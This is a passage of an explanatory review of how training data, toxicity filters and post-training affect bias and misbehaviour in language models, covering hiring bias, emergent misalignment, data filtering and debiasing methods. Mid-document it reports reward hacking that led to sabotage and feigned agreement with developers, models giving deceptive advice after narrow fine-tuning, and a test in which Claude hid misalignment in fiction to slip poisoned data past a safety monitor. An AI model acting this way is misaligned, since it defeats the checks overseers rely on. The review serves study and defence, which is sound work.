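Post-training is meant to make a model more helpful and less harmful, but it can also change how the model treats social groups. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. They generated CVs from public labour-market data and made eight versions of each, which explicitly described the candidate as a man or woman, Black or White, and disabled or not, in every combination. Each model chose between two differently qualified candidates, 70,800 times in all, and the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of qualifications on these choices from the effect of group membership.

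| Candidates compared | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more selections |
| Black with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The human figures come from a review of 169 field experiments in several countries. Employers in those experiments decided whether to reply to an application, while the models had to choose between two candidates, so the direction of the bias is more comparable than its size. On race, the models' bias ran in the opposite direction to the employers'. A model that simply imitated human hiring would favour White applicants, as the word embeddings of 2016 favoured their names.

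To find out where these preferences came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their pretrained versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the effects in the pretrained models were tiny. The regression weights are changes in log-odds. Converted to probabilities, they imply that the pretrained models would pick a woman over an otherwise identical man 50.6% of the time, and the post-trained models would do so 53.2% of the time.

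One could object that the pretrained models barely responded to anything. Qualifications and group membership together explained almost none of their choices. A model that picks candidates nearly at random cannot discriminate much, whatever associations it contains. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, show that even assistants can hold demographic associations that do not appear in their output. Post-training may simply have made the models more decisive, which would increase every weight at once. The regression results allow a check:

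| Characteristic | Weight before post-training | Weight after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Higher average skill level | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Higher grades | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
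| Required technical skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Most of the increase looks like greater decisiveness. Being a woman was worth 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 after, and being Black was worth 0.9 years before and 1.0 after. The disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Relative to other qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew more, by up to about half, but the disability penalty shrank relative to every qualification. Post-training therefore lowered disabled candidates' chances of selection, but it also made disability matter less relative to merit.

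The effects remain harmful despite the objection, because applicants face the final odds, and nobody would hire staff with a model that picks at random. A model can also give more weight to qualifications without giving more weight to race or gender.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models' decisions about applicants for 76 graduate occupations before and after post-training. Names signalled the applicants' race and gender, and graduation dates signalled their age. Measures of how well an applicant matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in decisions before post-training and 16.5% after. The share explained by race, gender and age hardly changed, from 1.5% to 1.6%.

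Their results for race and gender also depend heavily on a few models. On average, post-training shifted decisions towards Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The shift for race nearly disappears without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose pretrained versions had disfavoured Black applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points. In those two models, post-training mostly removed an existing bias. Because their pretrained versions were substantially biased, the near-absence of bias in Wang and colleagues' pretrained models is not a general rule.

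The treatment of older applicants changed more consistently. Post-training lowered the chance of an interview for people over 45, relative to those under 35, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and lowered it in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues then examined the published intermediate versions of Olmo 3 and traced the age bias to the stage in which the model imitates chosen examples. That stage also brought the largest improvement in selecting well-matched applicants.

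Post-training also made the models' choices more alike, which matters when many employers use them. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models would usually choose a rival. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% of cases to 17.3%, mainly because the models' assessments of qualifications became more similar. Among post-trained models, the rate averaged 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one.

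Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the disability penalty in Olmo 3's post-training data, which is public. They used other language models to label the 110,295 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, out of about 2.2 million. Disability appeared in 4.6% of these examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples that advocated equal standing for a group, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. By the model's final layer, post-training had shifted the internal signals for "female" and "Black" towards selection, and the signal for "disabled" slightly away from it.

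This explanation is plausible but untested. It rests on a comparison of three groups in one dataset, and nobody has retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrinks. If it is right, the cause is a shortage of certain examples, which a filter cannot supply because it only removes text. The broad account would still hold, since the bias would come from data, though from a much smaller collection that the developer chose deliberately.

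### Harm that spreads from narrow training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job by training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the harmful output with statements that women belong in the home and that AIs should rule humans. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

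The control experiments make imitation an unlikely explanation. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. In another control, the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, so the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone by writing it. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by a member of the team, reports basically no misalignment in that case either. The talk adds that the misaligned models still refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

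Later experiments produced emergent misalignment by training models on incorrect advice, and by using rewards as well as examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists cases in which harmless or unrelated data was enough to cause it. The paper also warns that two models can give the same share of misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers commonly use, yet misbehave in different ways. It applies the term "emergent misalignment" only to misbehaviour that falls outside the subject of the fine-tuning and does not come from a loss of ability.

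One explanation involves the pretraining text, which includes many stories and enables a model to continue text in the voices of many characters. An assistant that secretly writes unsafe code resembles a villain more than a competent helper, so fine-tuning on such code may make the model more likely to adopt villainous characters in general. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier evidence for this, a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern increases emergent misalignment, and suppressing the pattern reduces it.

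*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for the source of such patterns in pretraining data, using four open-weight models. Artificially strengthening a single pattern made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening patterns in misaligned models cut the rate to about 1%. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the responsible patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination among the highest-ranked. They used a public collection because the models' actual pretraining data are secret.

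On this view, pretraining text contributes to the harm, but that text is largely ordinary fiction. Removing every story with a villain would be a far larger change to the training data than removing hate speech, and might leave a model unable to recognise villainy. The ranking also does not show that these stories alone cause the misbehaviour, because the effect appears only after fine-tuning.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that harmful fine-tuning turns a model into a villain. They fine-tuned six models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and asked each resulting model 822 questions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each question was to the training examples in the model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance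 and harm of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such relationship.

Li and colleagues then instructed ordinary models to act as evil characters. Their harmful answers had no consistent relationship to distance, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from switching characters. The evidence is limited because the researchers averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which hides differences between individual questions, and because the automatic judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.60. Distance also predicts where the misbehaviour will appear but does not explain why unsafe code should lead to sexism at all. The two explanations are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens villainous patterns mainly in situations that resemble the training examples.

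In another experiment, they rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same. The share of misaligned answers fell in every case, by 52.5% on average. A data screen that checks only content would rate both versions the same, although training on one produces many more misaligned answers.

### Data that pass screening, and rewards that teach harm

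Training data can transmit a trait without mentioning it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass between models through unrelated data in the same way. A human reviewer would find only numbers, and a toxicity score of zero for every example would be accurate but would not reveal the trait.

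Anthropic researchers tested whether someone could exploit such gaps on purpose. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to produce training examples that would pass an automatic safety monitor but still make a small research model misaligned. The monitor resembled those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

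The test shows that screening offers weak protection against a determined attacker, and that harmful effects can survive in a kind of text that developers have good reasons to keep. It was designed to favour the attacker, though. A real attacker might not have the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic uses several other defences. The test therefore doesn't show how often such data occur by accident or how well they would work against a complete system.

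Misalignment can also develop without any harmful examples to screen. In reinforcement learning, which is post-training that uses rewards, a model sometimes satisfies an automatic check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports that reward hacking during a company's production training led to broad misalignment, including attempts at sabotage and pretending to share the developer's aims. The model generated the bad examples itself, and the reward reinforced them. Counting these examples as "data" would preserve the broad account, but it stretches the word, because the fault lay in the check and the remedy is to repair it.

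When the fault does lie in a fixed dataset, a better filter that measures each example's effect on the model may still help. Reddy and colleagues compute how each example would change a model's parameters and compare that with the change known harmful answers would make. They tested the method on Betley and colleagues' code examples, using two models that had already become misaligned. Given a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the method ranked the insecure one closer to the harmful answers 60% of the time for one model and 87% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

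They then applied it to Tulu 3, a public post-training collection of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose effect most resembled that of unsafe answers. Training on the rest lowered the success rate of an automated attack, which searches for ways around refusals, by up to 22%. This worked better than having a language model read the examples and pick out the unsafe ones, and it largely preserved the models' other abilities. The discarded examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, neither of which a toxicity classifier would be expected to flag.

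## Filtering harmful text out of the training data

A toxicity filter is simpler than the method Reddy and colleagues used. It removes documents that look hateful or obscene before pretraining begins, regardless of how each one would change the model. Developers have filtered web text this way since at least 2019, but many now publish little about how they do it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight kinds of filter meant to reduce harm, but no mention of any in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data for a recent open-weight model, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

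### From web page to training text

Filtering usually starts with the checks that take the least computing. The developers of the Falcon models rejected some pages by web address alone, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). They blocked 4.6 million domains and scored the remaining addresses by the suspicious words in them, weighted by severity.

The best-studied word-list filter is the one used to build C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 model. The filter discards any page that contains even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this filter. It cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million (an 8% reduction) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The discarded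 pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, as one would expect if longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

A classifier can take the rest of the sentence into account. Its developers train it on texts labelled by people or a larger model, so that it learns to predict the label. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a GPT-4 model score 10,000 web texts for harm and trained a small classifier on the results. They also had a second language model score the web text directly, and used whichever of the two scores was higher. Using the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. If each scorer alone caught 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 96% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 5.9% of harmless ones.

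The developer must then choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tried five thresholds on C4. The most lenient, 0.95, kept 98% of the data, and the strictest, 0.3, kept 61%.

The same toxicity threshold can remove very different amounts of text in different experiments. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reported in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that only 0.6% of C4 documents had a Perspective score of at least 0.5, yet the filter that Longpre and colleagues set at 0.5 removed 24% of the data. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that hadn't been filtered with the word list. Its highly toxic documents were also 2.5 times as long as the average document, which would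 raise the percentage removed if the 24% is a share of text rather than of documents. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

Finally, the filter removes text that scores above the threshold, usually a whole document at a time. One abusive comment can therefore cause the filter to discard the article above it. Filters can also remove smaller pieces, down to single tokens, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) does to remove a subject such as medicine.

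### A million documents

Suppose a developer filters a million documents, of which 2% are toxic. The filter correctly flags 80% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 3% of the others.

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Removed | 16,000 | 29,400 |
| Left in the training text | 4,000 | 950,600 |

The toxic share falls from 2% to 0.42%, at the price of 3% of the harmless text. But almost two-thirds of the removed documents are harmless, although the filter is wrong about only 3% of harmless documents. If p is the toxic share of the collection, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the toxic share of the removed documents is:

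pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f) = 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.0294) = 0.35

The result depends heavily on p, the share of documents that are toxic. If 20% of the documents were toxic, the same filter would remove 160,000 toxic documents and 24,000 harmless ones, so 87% of what it removed would be toxic. Toxic pages are rare on the open web, so most of the pages that even a fairly accurate filter removes are harmless.

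Now suppose that 50,000 of the million documents are in a particular dialect, that 2% of these are toxic too, and that the filter's false positive rate for the dialect is 6%. The filter removes 2,940 of the dialect's 49,000 harmless documents, compared with 1,470 at a 3% rate. The dialect's share of the remaining harmless text falls only slightly, from 5% to 4.85%. A stricter filter with the same two-to-one ratio, with false positive rates of 60% for the dialect and 30% for other text, would reduce that share to 2.9%.

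A classifier could realistically have twice the error rate on African-American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used hate-speech datasets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. *How AI Fails* (2025) measured false positives directly and found that a toxicity model wrongly flagged African-American English more often than standard American English at nearly every threshold.

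Part of the problem comes from the people who label the examples. Later work by Sap and colleagues, also described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Developers increasingly replace human annotators with language models, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models as annotators, and 18 rated texts in African-American English as more toxic than texts in standard American English.

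There is also little text in the dialect to lose. It makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). At the lower figure, 70 in a million documents would be in the dialect.

### What filtering does to the model

Gehman and colleagues had reduced GPT-2's toxicity by training it further on non-toxic text. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, instead filtered the text before pretraining. They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. They then measured toxicity probability over 25 continuations, as in RealToxicityPrompts.

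| Documents removed | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Removing the first 15% of documents brought more than half of the improvement on non-toxic prompts. The filter then discarded pages with scores between 0.05 and 0.2, which few readers would call toxic, and this brought less improvement. Even the model trained on the cleanest 22% produced at least one toxic continuation for 17% of non-toxic prompts.

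Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the text and to score the models, so they also asked people to rate the output. The human toxicity ratings fell too, confirming that their methods, which included filtering and steering the output, reduced toxicity. Most of the remaining high scores were classifier errors. Among outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75, human toxicity ratings dropped nearly to zero as the interventions grew stronger. In one detoxified model, 30.2% of these high-scoring texts contained the word "gay". Once a model produces little toxic text, a lower Perspective score may mean only that the model mentions gay people less often.

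Longpre and colleagues looked for side effects of filtering by pretraining 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying one feature of the training text at a time. To test how well a model recognises toxicity, they trained it further on labelled examples and had it classify new ones. The table gives their results for C4 as percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered text.

| Text removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
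|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |
| The least toxic text | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Every step towards less toxic output also weakened the model's ability to recognise toxicity, though the loss varied between tests. At the strictest threshold, the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, but the score on the final round of DynaHate, a test whose examples are designed to fool classifiers, fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The extra training on labelled examples did not make up for what the model had missed in pretraining. This loss matters to anyone who wants to use the model to moderate content. Some later researchers have also found that toxic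 pretraining text makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards.

The classifier worked better than the word list. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed slightly more data and harmed recognition equally, but it cut toxic output by 35%, compared with 26% for the list.

The decline in question answering is harder to interpret because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, a filtered model also has less text to learn from. But they also tested quality filters, which keep pages resembling Wikipedia and books, and found that these improved question answering while removing up to half the data. The same filters increased toxic output by 7 to 11%. Books partly explain this increase, because they scored as the most toxic part of one collection and among the best written. Developers almost always filter for quality, so part of the reduction in toxic output from a toxicity filter may only offset the increase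 from the quality filter.

Both experiments used models that are small by current standards, and neither trained them to be assistants. They show that filtering makes a pretrained model less likely to produce toxic text but doesn't eliminate the tendency. Further training can bring toxicity back. *Optimus* (2025) found that chatbots became toxic when fine-tuned on data that still contained the toxic examples a classifier had missed. Filtering seems to have a more lasting effect on specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that this is because a model needs precise information to help with a biological weapon, whereas it can produce rude text without any.

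### Labels, rewriting and commentary

Removing a document from the training data also removes the facts in it. A history of lynching and a post celebrating a lynching may use many of the same words, so a filter may remove both, and a model trained on neither will learn little about the subject. Since 2025, researchers have tried to keep such material and change how the model learns from it.

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text they had scored from 0 (safe) to 5. They kept the texts that scored 0. A language model rewrote those that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. It turned texts that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives reasons, and then into short moral lessons. The researchers also inserted a marker at random points in unsafe passages, at about one position in twenty. When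 the finished model generates text, each step of a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the marker.

The researchers mainly measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. All the models had near-zero rates after safety training, so the researchers trained them a little more on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken safeguards, and tested them again.

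| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with markers and the search procedure | 8.4% |

The second row has attracted the most attention, because filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe material can't learn how to respond to it. But five percentage points is a modest difference, and the result does not contradict Longpre and colleagues, who measured how often a model produces toxic text. Attack success measures whether it helps a user who asks for something harmful. Filtering can reduce toxic output while leaving attack success unchanged or higher. Earlier evidence supports using labels to reduce toxicity itself.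 Maini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Korbak and colleagues, in which labelling pretraining text according to human preferences produced less toxic models than fine-tuning did, though the models had only about 100 million parameters.

Marking the text during pretraining mattered. When the researchers added the markers only in later training, attack success was about 30%.

Rewriting can also distort facts, which attack success does not measure. In one published example, the original text describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about an old picture. Its opening lines omit the town and the year, and describe the victims as hanging from trees, a detail that is not in the original. A model trained on billions of words of such text may learn a gentler tone but also a less specific account of history.

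Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, question whether safe text is enough even in principle. They invented a set of drugs and effects so that they could control everything a small model read. They counted a sentence stating that drug B leads to heart failure as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. They counted the reverse, that heart failure can be caused by drug B, as unsafe, because it answers someone who wants to cause harm. They removed every unsafe sentence from the pretraining text and later taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

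The model still learned the reverse direction. When an attacker supplied the first word of a reply, the model gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of the time after further training on harmless data. Rewriting the unsafe sentences as warnings was less effective, with rates of 43.0% before the further training and 62.0% after it. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on ordinary medical questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

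In their own method, a small classifier inserts a label after each passage of up to about 100 words, marking it "safe" or "unsafe" and, where relevant, naming the type of harm. The text ends after an "unsafe" label, so the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses the same format, and the finished model labels its own answers as it writes. In the artificial world, this cut the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on ordinary questions. The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real web text, and it resisted attacks better than either a conventionally trained model or the one Maini and colleagues had released.

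The artificial world provides strong evidence against relying on filters, but only for facts that a reader can infer by reversing a statement. Insults don't have to be inferred this way. The comparison with Maini and colleagues' model is also rough, because the two teams used different training text at every stage. A model that checks its own output and stops has something close to a built-in guardrail, so the benefit doesn't come from the pretraining text alone.

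### Who loses text

All these methods depend on a classifier or a list to decide which text is harmful, and their mistakes affect some groups more than others. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list disproportionately removed documents in African-American English and documents about LGBTQ+ people. The list doesn't account for context, so it treats sex education like pornography. *Detoxifying language models risks marginalizing minority voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that methods for reducing toxicity can amplify social biases, and Welbl and colleagues confirmed this with more models and more groups.

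Welbl and colleagues found that stronger interventions against toxicity raised the model's prediction loss more on African-American English than on White-aligned English, and more on text about women than on text about men. Among the four ethnic groups they compared, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans. Reducing toxicity can therefore make a model work less well for some groups.

Classifiers can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. If most of the training examples that contain "gay" are insults, the word itself raises a text's toxicity score. This happens even when nobody intends it, and it affects text about the group regardless of who wrote it.

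The size of the effect depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of named people in samples of web text and applied seven filters. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men, but applying the removal rates for all four groups they studied lowers women's share of the mentions only from 21.5% to about 21.2%. A quality filter modelled on GPT-2's training text removed far more sentences overall, and more about men than about women. This would raise women's share to about 24.7%, a larger change that would not show up in an audit of toxicity filters alone.

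The most detailed audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compares four pretraining filters with three guardrails on sentences from the web that mention people's gender or region of origin. The filters were two word lists (C4's and one drawn from the slur database Hatebase) and two classifiers (Dolma's and HateBERT). The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic team's MD-Judge.

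| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Only C4's list and the three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The two classifiers meant for pretraining text showed no such gap, and the Hatebase list flagged these mentions less often because it contains few slurs against transgender people. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard also agreed with C4's crude list more closely than with any other filter. A developer who uses C4's list is therefore more likely to remove a sentence about a transgender person from the training text, and the guardrails are more likely to block such a sentence when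 the model is in use.

The paper describes these percentages as rates among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. That can't be quite right, because the four rates would then add up to at least 100% for each group, and for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. Whatever the exact base, the sample contains far more suspect text than the web does. The percentages therefore don't show how often a filter would remove an ordinary sentence, and the differences between groups are more informative than the percentages themselves.

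A higher flag rate also does not necessarily mean a higher false positive rate. Some web text about transgender people is pornographic or hateful, and is correctly flagged. The figures for Central America suggest that flag rates depend heavily on the kind of page. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention the region and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, while the Hatebase list flagged 0.2%. Rates so close to 100% probably result more from a batch of similar pages, such as sexual advertisements, than from the names of countries.

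*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) changes only the group named in a sentence, to separate bias in the models from differences between the test sentences. The language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the wording was the same for every group, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the gap therefore came from the test sentences, some of which contain reclaimed slurs or quoted abuse. The gaps in missed hate speech persisted, so the models overlooked attacks on some groups more often than identical attacks on others.

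A community that often uses reclaimed slurs loses text whether the filter's classifier reacts to the group's name or to its vocabulary, but the two problems need different remedies. Balancing the names in the classifier's training data will fix only the first. Fixing the second requires labelled examples of how the community talks.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues also had two linguistics undergraduates read 500 sentences and decide whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

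The two figures are high partly because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and a sentence that only one system flags is more likely to be harmless. Two annotators are also very few for such a subjective question, and they gave different answers for 15% of the sentences. Still, by the reasoning in the million-document example, most of the text that an ordinary filter removes from ordinary web pages would be harmless.

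Labeling harmful text instead of removing it doesn't avoid these errors. *Beyond Safe Data* takes its labels from a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, whose larger version flagged 68.3% of the transgender mentions in the audit. If the smaller version makes similar mistakes, the training text will repeatedly pair harmless sentences about transgender people with the word "unsafe" and then stop, and the model will learn to do the same.

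## Training against stereotypes and hostile prompts

Filtering can't correct a stereotype that comes from individually harmless sentences, such as those about nurses in the earlier example. Developers can instead add text that contradicts the pattern, penalise a model for using information about people's groups, or search for prompts that draw out bad answers and train the model to answer them better.

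### Swapping the group terms

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence that mentions a group, with the group terms swapped. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes the simplest version, which uses a list of 124 pairs of gendered words. Since "man" and "woman" are a pair, a model that trains on "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also trains on "the man cleaned the kitchen". In the nurse example, 90 sentences with "she" and 10 with "he" become 100 of each. The loss is then lowest when the model gives both pronouns a probability of 0.5.

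Swapping gendered words can produce false sentences. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) avoid another kind of error by leaving a gendered word unchanged when it refers to a named person. Otherwise, a passage about Queen Elizabeth would refer to her as "he" and "king". The rule keeps facts about real people correct, but it also preserves any imbalance in how the text describes them, and much of news and history is about named people.

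Lu and colleagues tested the method on a program that identifies which words in a text refer to the same person. They gave it pairs of sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and the same sentence with "she". They measured bias as the average gap, across many occupations, between the program's scores for linking the occupation to "he" and to "she". They also tried Bolukbasi and colleagues' method of adjusting the program's word embeddings to remove gender from neutral words.

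| Method | Occupation bias | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 67.2 |
| Adjusted word embeddings | 2.03 | 67.1 |
| Swapped copies | 1.03 | 67.4 |
| Both | 0.51 | 67.1 |

Swapping cut the bias by 66% without reducing accuracy, and combining the two methods cut it by 83%. The researchers also found that bias grew as the loss fell during training on the original text, and that swapped copies counteracted this growth. The increase in bias fits the standard account.

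The test makes the method look better than it is, though, because it measures bias with the same kind of swap used in training. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping every gendered word can be expected to remove the bias on their measure. As with swapped names on CVs, a low score is therefore little evidence of how a model treats signs of gender that the swap leaves unchanged.

The method is also harder to apply outside English. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out that in inflected languages, a swap must also change the other words that agree with the person's gender. In French, for example, swapping a male nurse for a female one changes the article, the noun and usually any adjective.

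Even in English, training on swapped text can weaken a model's language ability because the text departs from the way people write. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by having a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then discard the rewritten sentences that the smaller model is most uncertain about, for example the top 30%. They report less gender bias than with ordinary swapping and no loss of language ability in five models, the largest being Llama 3.2 1B. But the context that the larger model adds may introduce new stereotypes.

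### Training against a second network

Swapping changes only the words on a list. Adversarial debiasing tries to remove any trace of a person's group, whichever words carry it. The main network learns a task, such as rating CVs, and converts each CV into a set of internal numbers along the way. A second network, the adversary, reads those numbers and learns to guess a protected attribute such as gender. Meanwhile, the main network learns to minimise:

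task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The minus sign means that the main network's total loss falls when the adversary guesses badly, and the weight λ determines by how much. Suppose one representation of the CVs gives a task loss of 0.30 but makes gender easy to guess, so the adversary's loss is only 0.20. Another gives a task loss of 0.35 but leaves the adversary guessing at random between two equally common genders, for a loss of 0.69. With λ at 0.5, the total losses are 0.20 and almost zero, so training favours the second representation. With λ at 0.05, they are 0.29 and 0.32, so training favours the first.

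The method can fail when proxies for the attribute remain. For example, in a set of CVs from 100 women and 100 men, 30 of the women and 5 of the men might have taken a career break. If the main network's internal numbers record the break but nothing else related to gender, the adversary can predict gender correctly at most 62.5% of the time. Its loss will be 0.63, not far below the 0.69 for random guessing. With λ at 1, the main network will keep using the career break if this lowers its task loss by more than 0.06. If it then rejects everyone who has taken a break, it will reject 30% of the women and 5% of the men, even though the adversary has nearly failed to predict gender.

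A larger λ would stop the network from using the break, but it would also suppress other useful information that correlates with gender. Even if the adversary fails completely, a more powerful network might still recover the attribute from the same numbers.

Adversarial debiasing also requires a defined task and a label for each person's group. The developer of a recruitment tool may have both, but a general assistant performs thousands of tasks, and most of its training text does not record who wrote it or which groups it concerns.

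### Searching for failures

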